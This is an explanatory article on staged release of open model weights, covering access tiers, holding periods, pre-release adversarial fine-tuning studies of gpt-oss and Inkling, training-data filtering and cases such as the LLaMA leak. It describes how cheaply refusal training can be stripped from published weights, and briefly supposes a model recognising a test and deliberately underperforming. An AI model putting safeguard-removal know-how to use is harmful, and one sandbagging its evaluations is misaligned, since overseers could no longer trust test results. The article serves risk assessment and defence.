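# Layered safeguards for the staged release of model weights, and when they fail together

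## Staged release and the safeguards used at each stage

In a staged release, the developer of an AI model widens access step by step, deciding before each step whether to go ahead. A few testers may get the model first, then selected companies, then anyone with an account. For some models, the last step is a public download of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without the developer's help, and the developer cannot get them back. The earlier steps give the developer a chance to find a danger, or to let others prepare for it, while it can still withdraw access.

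During a staged release, developers rely on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop or reduce harm. Safety engineers call them barriers, and they use the term "defence in depth" for layering several of them in the hope that if one fails, another will work.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described three consequences of publishing them. First, people can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or merging it with other models, which usually takes much less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Second, the developer can no longer control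 or monitor what users do with the model. Third, users can run the model on their own or rented machines without sending their data to the developer.

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Such a release is usually not open source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Some also attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models.

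A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point when he postponed the company's open-weight release in July 2025. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quotes him as saying, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

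Some developers have tried to withdraw models after releasing them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, it continued to circulate widely after it was eventually withdrawn. The reason for a withdrawal may only appear once the model is in use. Microsoft (2025) removed the code of a text-to-speech system from its public repository eleven days after the system's release, after discovering that people were using it in ways the company had not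 intended.

Even after an irreversible release, not everybody has the model. Halting downloads can still slow the spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and Bengio and colleagues think a takedown is a significant barrier to casual misusers. Users also need suitable hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. But these obstacles mostly hold back people who make little effort to overcome them. People can rent the hardware, and smaller models trained to imitate a large one may run on a personal computer.

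### Why developers publish weights anyway

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most researchers and companies will never train one. With published weights, they can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and a bank or hospital can use the model without sending records to another company. Bengio and colleagues add that more outsiders can look for flaws, though they won't necessarily find them. Published weights also help safety research. Casper and colleagues cite independent work on R1, which was near the frontier when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it. That work was possible because DeepSeek had published the weights.

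Another argument for releasing weights is that it limits the power of a few firms. If only those firms can inspect and alter capable models, they decide how everyone else's models behave. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk. Staged release is mainly a method for the harder cases, where a model's danger is uncertain.

### From internal use to public download

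*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative AI releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The levels in current use owe much to this list, though its second item describes movement between levels. The paper's main example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months. The intervals gave OpenAI and outside partners time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Each stage of that release brought a bigger model, whereas a stage today more often gives more people access to the same model, or gives the same people more control over it.

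*A Safe Path to Open Weights* discusses what each stage is for and proposes choosing, at every step, the most open option that the evidence supports. The AI company Thinking Machines published it in July 2026 after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Combining the proposal with Solaiman's levels gives a sequence of roughly six stages.

The first stage is internal use, when only the developer's staff can run the model and testing begins. Mistakes are easiest to correct here, but Solaiman notes that nobody outside the organisation can study a fully closed system, so only the developer can evaluate the model.

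Next, the developer lets a small number of vetted organisations send inputs to the model. Thinking Machines wants defenders to have this access early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Its precedent is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar stage in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to start with 20 government-approved partners at the Trump administration's request. Both models were closed, so this stage is useful even when the developer doesn't release the weights afterwards.

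The third stage is a monitored API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The public can now use the model, and the developer can log requests and block accounts. Thinking Machines' aim at this stage is to learn which kinds of misuse may appear once these controls are removed. The evidence is limited because people who know that a company is watching will probably save their worst requests for an unmonitored copy.

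Hosted fine-tuning goes further by letting users train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service under the name Tinker, says that this captures most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. It also concedes that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than sending requests alone. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer preparing for an open release will typically not want to restrict what people train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. They conclude that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data, but users who expect to be banned or reported to the police may still do so. A developer cannot both block harmful fine-tuning and observe its full effects, so it has to decide which of the two the stage is for.

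A gated download gives the weights to approved people, often researchers. Thinking Machines would give vetted safety researchers "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internals. It credits such work on open models with showing how shallow refusal training is. White-box access need not involve a download. For downloadable systems, Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical control because an approved user can send the files to someone else. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release began. A cautious developer should therefore assume that release may become irreversible once the first copy leaves its control, even if the announced public release is months away.

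The last stage is the public download, after which the developer has no further stage in which to change its mind.

Some options fall between hosting a model and letting users download it. A developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, lock the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it. Casper and colleagues treat these options as niche. The encryption methods they survey work in practice only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has, and attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part of a split model if that part is small.

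The order of the stages is not fixed, and Thinking Machines is explicit that they do not automatically end in publication. Similarly, under a policy DeepSeek adopted in December 2026, approval to offer a model through its website or API does not by itself permit publication of the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Thinking Machines lists two open questions about staged release, which are what would justify moving from one stage to the next and how to measure whether society is ready. Without an answer to the first, the stages mostly give a developer points at which to pause, with no criteria for when to proceed.

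### How testing, access tiers and holding periods should work

Testing should find dangerous capabilities before outsiders can use them. Testers give the model tasks in areas such as cyberattack or biology and see how far it gets. Elicitation is the effort they put into bringing out everything the model can do, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For an open-weight candidate, ordinary testing leaves out the main threat, which is that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Developers can test for this with adversarial fine-tuning, in which they train the model further to find out what it can do once its safeguards are gone. Thinking Machines did this for both Inkling models, alongside internal tests and tests by four outside organisations, and judged that publication was unlikely to add material risk. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full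 access to the model one of the two most important techniques for open-weight releases. Testing reduces harm only if a bad result changes the release decision.

Access tiers limit who can use the model and how. A tier is a group of users with a defined kind of access, such as vetted partners or paying API customers. The developer checks who the members are, limits their use, and can expel them. This assumes that the developer will either screen out dangerous users or catch them later. It also assumes that members do not share their access, but Solaiman mentions shared passwords and shared screens as ordinary ways of doing so.

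A holding period is a set time between first making a model available and publishing its weights. It rests on an analogy with software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to release a fix before telling the public. The analogy is imperfect because a new model may expose many weaknesses in many organisations, rather than one specific flaw, and some of those organisations are slow to install any fix. A holding period also achieves little unless defenders can use the model during it, or at least learn what the model can do.

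Defenders learn by working with capable models, but widening access to help them also widens the group that could misuse the model. Thinking Machines acknowledges this tension and adds that the stages must move quickly, because lessons from an old model lose their value as newer ones arrive. Solaiman, however, found no standard interval between stages and estimated that substantial research on social harms takes weeks, months and sometimes years. No single holding period can be both short enough to keep the lessons useful and long enough for that research.

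### Which safeguards survive publication

A hosted safeguard works only while the developer runs the model. The developer builds a weight-level safeguard into the weights themselves, so every copy includes it. The table draws on the classifications of the UK AI Security Institute and of Casper and colleagues, and on Solaiman's point about licences.

| Safeguard | Type | After the weights are public |
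|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Hosted | Stop working against anyone who chooses to run the model without them |
| Monitoring, rate limits and account bans | Hosted | Stop, because the developer no longer sees or controls the use |
| Identity checks on users | Hosted | Stop, because copies pass from person to person |
| Patches and rollback | Hosted | Stop as a general remedy; users may ignore a corrected version |
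| Licence terms | Legal | Still bind users, but the developer can rarely detect a breach |
| Refusal training | Weight-level | Remains in the files, but users can remove it cheaply |
| Tamper-resistant training | Weight-level | Remains, and makes removal somewhat more laborious |
| Filtering of training data | Weight-level | Remains, and is the most promising of these against retraining |
| Identifying marks in the weights | Weight-level | Often remain, and help to trace copies without preventing misuse |
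| Repairs that defenders made during earlier stages | Outside the model | Remain, wherever people installed them |

Developers of closed models rely most on the safeguards in the upper rows of the table, and releasing the weights removes them all on the same day. Filters shipped with the weights still offer some protection against accidents and unskilled misuse, and other companies can build them into products.

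The table's weight-level rows need a caveat. Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their models withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for around several hundred steps. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes of computing to break and cost tens of dollars.

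Filtering the training data works better than adding defences after training, because a model has no hidden knowledge of a subject it never learned. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well. But Casper and colleagues, some of whom took part in that study, report that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. Another team's filter made no useful difference to gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can help against hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

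### Residual risk, marginal risk and joint failure

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for all the safeguards. It depends on each safeguard's failure probability (the chance that it does not work when needed) and on whether the safeguards tend to fail together.

NTIA defines marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. It also asks how much risk a future release would add to that of the weights already in circulation. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a new release may have a high residual risk but a low marginal risk. Thinking Machines based its case for releasing Inkling mainly on marginal risk.

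This is a reasonable way to avoid blaming one release for a danger that exists without it, but the baseline changes with each release. Each developer can compare its model with the last one published, find only a small difference and release it. Bengio and colleagues warn that such small increases can add up to a substantial rise in total risk. NTIA itself says that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

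Safeguards can fail independently or together, as two alarm clocks can. If each clock runs on its own good battery, a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the other more likely. Their failures are independent, and the second clock adds protection. If both clocks are plugged into the same socket, a power cut stops both. Their failures are then correlated, meaning that they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. The power cut is a common cause, a single event or weakness that makes several safeguards fail. The second clock still helps if the first one breaks, but not in a power cut. Separate clocks with batteries from the same old packet are a milder case of correlation.

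The safeguards in a staged release can fail together when they depend on the same tests. A developer whose tests miss a dangerous capability may therefore admit too many people to the early tiers and set too short a holding period.

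## What tests on model weights show before release

A pre-release test is itself a safeguard, and it fails when testers clear a dangerous model. Its failure probability is the share of dangerous models that testers would clear. Testers can also raise a false alarm about a harmless model, which delays a useful release but does not lead to misuse.

Tests may miss dangerous capabilities because testers examine a version of the model that no attacker would use, put too little effort into eliciting its capabilities, or ask questions that have little to do with causing harm. Testing the wrong version is the easiest of these mistakes to avoid, but large developers were still making it in 2024.

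### Testing the version an attacker would use

Refusal rates are a poor guide to the danger of an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that the teams behind Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Those rates describe only the released models, before an attacker has modified them.

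A model's safety gap is the difference between what it does with its safeguards intact and what it can do once someone has removed them. Testing only the intact model can be misleading. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on Gryphon Free Response, a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, so OpenAI could not tell from that score what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

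The problem grows after release, because people publish altered copies of a model and others alter those copies again. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model that passed its evaluation may have descendants that would have failed, and no mechanism exists for testing them before people use them. The same paper says that removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a required part of any worst-case assessment of open weights.

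In adversarial fine-tuning, testers first decide what kind of attacker to imitate, including the attacker's skill and budget, then alter a copy of the model as that attacker might. They run the same tests on the original model and the altered copy, and compare the scores with those of other models and, where possible, human experts. The best performance they can get from the altered copy is their estimate of the worst case, though an attacker with better data or more patience could exceed it.

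### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised training data and had a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

The team first made a copy of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. It then tried to make copies as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers a model's ability to improve itself. The team left out self-improvement because it thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

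For comparison, the team tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of its framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals. The table gives the results for the copy of gpt-oss that the team had trained to be as capable as possible in biology.

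| Biology test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
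| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better, by a statistically significant margin |

The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding and fixing errors in protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that skill.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and advanced biology. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The comparison excludes Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

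In cybersecurity, removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused in these tests. The team used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Extra training may have raised scores slightly on professional-level puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team also used five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps, and no model, including o3, succeeded in any of them without hints.

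Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends partly on how the study compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. The team did not have the capacity to fine-tune the rivals in the same way, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is the safer error when claiming that the marginal risk is small.

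The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, so o3 was not its most worrying biology model. Scoring below o3 means scoring below a model that was itself under the High threshold, but the scores do not show how far under it o3 was. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on the tacit-knowledge test. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back, and nobody knows exactly how scores on them translate into real danger.

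### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines published a short account of its tests on Inkling and Inkling-Small. The internal tests covered dangerous subjects such as biology and hacking, a wide range of ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. For the dangerous subjects, the company tested what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It reports results similar to those of other open-weight models.

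Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, and each took a different area:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
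- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming and sabotage.

None of the tests found that Inkling had a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The tests that examined safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

The four groups divided the testing between them, which limited how much protection they gave against any one group's mistakes. Of the four, only FAR.AI looked for biological capabilities. If it had missed one, the company's internal tests were the only other check.

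Thinking Machines also fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. OpenAI trained gpt-oss further in biology and hacking, but Thinking Machines does not mention doing so with its variants. If its description is complete, the study imitated an attacker who removes a model's refusals but does not train it further in those fields.

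The company's account, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, does not give scores, name the models used for comparison, or specify whether FAR.AI tested the stripped variants or only the intact models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Inkling scored well below its rivals or level with them. OpenAI, by contrast, named its comparison models and published its test designs and a list of weaknesses in its own study.

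Thinking Machines assessed whether a model makes existing dangerous knowledge easier to use, which capability scores can miss. It considered how Inkling handled images and sound, how easily people could customise it, and how accessible it was. The company concluded that neither model meaningfully widened access to dangerous capabilities, because people could already download models at least as strong in these areas.

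### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study with the UK AI Security Institute, models trained on filtered data resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model saw all the training text. For the others, they searched the text for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which selected the ones to keep. Filtering added less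 than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. In comparison models that had learned the material before defences were added, the defences failed far sooner. Filtering did not visibly reduce the models' ability in other subjects.

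When the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before, but the added defences quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own business could therefore remove an added defence without meaning to or noticing.

Filtering did not help when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, one of the added defences, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, and it did prevent correct answers in this test. But no model, even with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

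This limit matters more if the model adds something that a reader couldn't get from the text alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, and they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract to hand. The test shows that filtered models can look up an answer, but it gives little evidence about whether they could combine many difficult papers into a workable plan, which would matter much more to an attacker.

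The resistance to further training also has limits. The researchers' attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and an attacker who could run it could easily train for longer. The researchers think good training material may be the real obstacle. They took theirs from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

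The models were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers measured only factual knowledge related to biological threats, mostly through multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

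OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without this cut. They found no sign that the cut had weakened gpt-oss in biology.

Halving a dataset may leave enough behind to learn from. Or a larger model may be able to work out what its training data lacked, a possibility Thinking Machines also raises. The two studies differ too much in model size, filtering and tests to show which explanation is right, so a developer of a large model cannot assume that filtering will give the protection seen in *Deep Ignorance*.

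### The record of tamper-resistant training

Before *Deep Ignorance*, some researchers hoped to protect knowledge that a model had already learned. Tamper-resistant training is extra training intended to make later attempts to remove a model's safeguards fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues described their method as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered.

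Other researchers soon got worse results. Evaluations by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, both cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly. Models protected this way also wrote less fluently and lost ability in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison for these reasons and because it was expensive and delicate to apply.

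The weakness probably arises because training after the main phase changes a model only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues quote work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. A little more training on a relevant task can bring those abilities back.

Testers can use the same finding to look for hidden capabilities. In a model tampering evaluation, they alter the model's weights or internal signals and see whether a capability that seemed absent returns. If it does, the capability was present but suppressed. If many different kinds of tampering fail to restore it, there is much stronger evidence that the model never had it. These evaluations are also useful for closed models, since a developer can tamper with its own copy even if users cannot.

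Developers of defences also used to choose which attacks to test them against, which made it easy to overestimate how durable the defences were. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field, because studies use different attacks, assumptions about attackers, and measures of success. It introduces a shared, open-source set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. A shared set makes it harder for developers to pick only attacks that their defence can survive, but it cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

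Results from before 2025 therefore give little reason to count tamper-resistant training as a strong safeguard in a release decision.

### What a clean result supports

Testers can show that a model will give dangerous help, but if they fail to get any, they have shown only that they couldn't with the tools, data, budget and time they had. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own attacks, which they say give a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

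Wallace and colleagues name several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and did not cover every skill. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no examples of unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although earlier studies had improved results with software that tracks progress and divides work among several agents. They also did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

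When several different methods of improving a model stop producing gains, the model is less likely to have hidden abilities. The team had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, which brought no improvement. In cybersecurity, other methods added no more than four percentage points. All of these methods came from the same team, though, and may have shared its blind spots.

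Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their data, that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

They also argue that poor results on cybersecurity tests are more informative than good ones. A model that solves practice puzzles may still be unable to carry out a real attack, whereas one that cannot solve them probably lacks skills that a real attack requires. This reasoning is sound when a model fails because the task is beyond it, but many of the failures they observed had more mundane causes, such as misjudging how long a tool would run, ignoring hints or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Better supporting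 software might correct some of those faults even if the model knew no more about hacking. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, or gain abilities after its release as others build better tools for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a clean test result should lower a developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidate models are dangerous. Testers miss 30 of those 100 and raise false alarms about 90 of the 900 harmless models. Of the 840 models with a clean result, 30 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 in 10 to 1 in 28.

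If weak elicitation makes the testers miss 80 of the 100 dangerous models and everything else stays the same, 890 models pass, and 80 of them are dangerous. Passing then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 11, even though the developer can truthfully announce that the model passed its tests.

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines gives a figure for how often its tests would miss a dangerous model. Such a figure would be hard to obtain, because testers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous. The margins of error that OpenAI reports describe how much a score might vary if the team repeated the test, and they would be just as small if the test measured the wrong thing.

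A reassuring test result also goes out of date if it depends on a comparison with other models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. A developer that compared a new model with GLM-5.2 would be using a much more capable baseline than OpenAI had in August 2025. Because baselines shift, Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

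Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the published model, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit of openness. But their findings come too late to affect the model's release.

### How much testing is proportionate

Most developers of open-weight models test much less than this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing practices, largely designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four approaches suited to those risks, which they call "proportional evaluation" and number PE1 to PE4. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

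Some developers may have done more testing than they disclosed, but undisclosed tests give people outside the company no assurance. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open-weight models, and limited incentive to work on robust safeguards.

The main objection to asking for more testing is cost. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and even it could not afford to give every comparison model the same treatment. A university group or a small company could not run such a study. Exhaustive testing would also delay releases for researchers, hospitals and others who want to run a model themselves, and would favour the large firms whose power open weights are supposed to limit.

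*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a way to weigh this objection. It uses "proportionality" in the legal sense, in which a requirement should achieve its purpose without imposing an excessive burden. If two evaluations are equally informative, a regulator should prefer the less burdensome one. To apply this rule, regulators need to know how informative and burdensome each evaluation is, and the paper recommends that researchers document both. It leaves the minimum amount of information an evaluation must provide as a question for further research.

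In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving it a web browser. Specialised training in biology took much more expertise and added less. A small developer could therefore learn a good deal by testing a version of its model without refusals and with ordinary tools. This would cost a fraction of what OpenAI's full study did, so cost is a weak objection to such a test.

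The objection has more force against a full worst-case study for every release. If a small model is clearly weaker than several already available for download, the developer would probably learn little from such a study. For a model near the frontier, a testing budget of a few million dollars would be around one per cent of a training bill in the hundreds of millions. Delay is the harder problem, since a thorough study may hold up a release while competitors publish theirs.

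## What past releases show about access tiers and holding periods

Some developers have accepted a delay anyway. Their releases show how long access tiers and holding periods lasted, and what people learned before the weights came out. There are few cases, and much of the record comes from the developers themselves.

### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. *Staged release*, a forum post sceptical of the practice, quotes the timetable from OpenAI's report. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. In May it also published sample texts from all four versions, including the two it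 was still withholding, so that other researchers could learn to detect machine-written text and look for biases in it.

Outside partners studied the larger versions in the meantime, and OpenAI summarised their work when it released the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The last increase in size made little difference to the ratings, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

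The intervals therefore gave OpenAI evidence it could use in its next decision. Staging by size works like this only if a smaller version can already do, less well, whatever the larger one will do. That was roughly true of GPT-2's prose, but it would be a poor assumption for a skill that appears suddenly as models grow.

The delay also gave less protection than its length suggests. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for about ten more weeks, while anyone could download a near-equivalent.

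### LLaMA in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied individually and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study such models, and it presented the application process as a guard against misuse. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them.

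The restricted tier had lasted a week, too short for the approved researchers to learn much about the models' dangers. Meta had not announced a later public stage, so there was no holding period to cut short and no set of tests left to finish. Meta kept approving applicants after the leak, but people could now get LLaMA without its approval. A leak of this kind ends every safeguard that depends on the developer's control of the weights, not just the restricted tier.

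OpenAI had also shared the larger versions of GPT-2, but with only a few partners. Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers across the field, and one careless or uncooperative recipient was enough to leak them. If Meta had let the same researchers use LLaMA on its own servers, they would have had no weights to pass on, though they could have studied less of the model's inner workings.

### OpenAI's delays in 2025

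OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025 and cited safety only the second time. In June, Sam Altman said that OpenAI needed more time because its research team had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July, shortly before the new release date, he postponed the model again, without setting another date, to run further safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

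The public could not use the model during those 25 days, so defenders had no chance to prepare with it. The delay was therefore a longer testing stage rather than a holding period. It gave OpenAI more evidence, and the company's adversarial fine-tuning study of gpt-oss contributed to the decision to publish. Altman had left the date open, so OpenAI could have delayed the release further after a bad result without breaking a promise.

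A gap before publication may have nothing to do with safety, as the June postponement shows. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced its Kimi K3 model but was not due to publish the weights until the end of the month. Another company announced a delay in August. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said this was, to the best of his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for releasing weights late (quoted in eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). If he is right, Moonshot gave no such reason publicly for Kimi K3, and its gap should not count as a safety measure.

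### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. GLM-5.3 was built from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. The only change was in post-training, the further training that follows the main phase.

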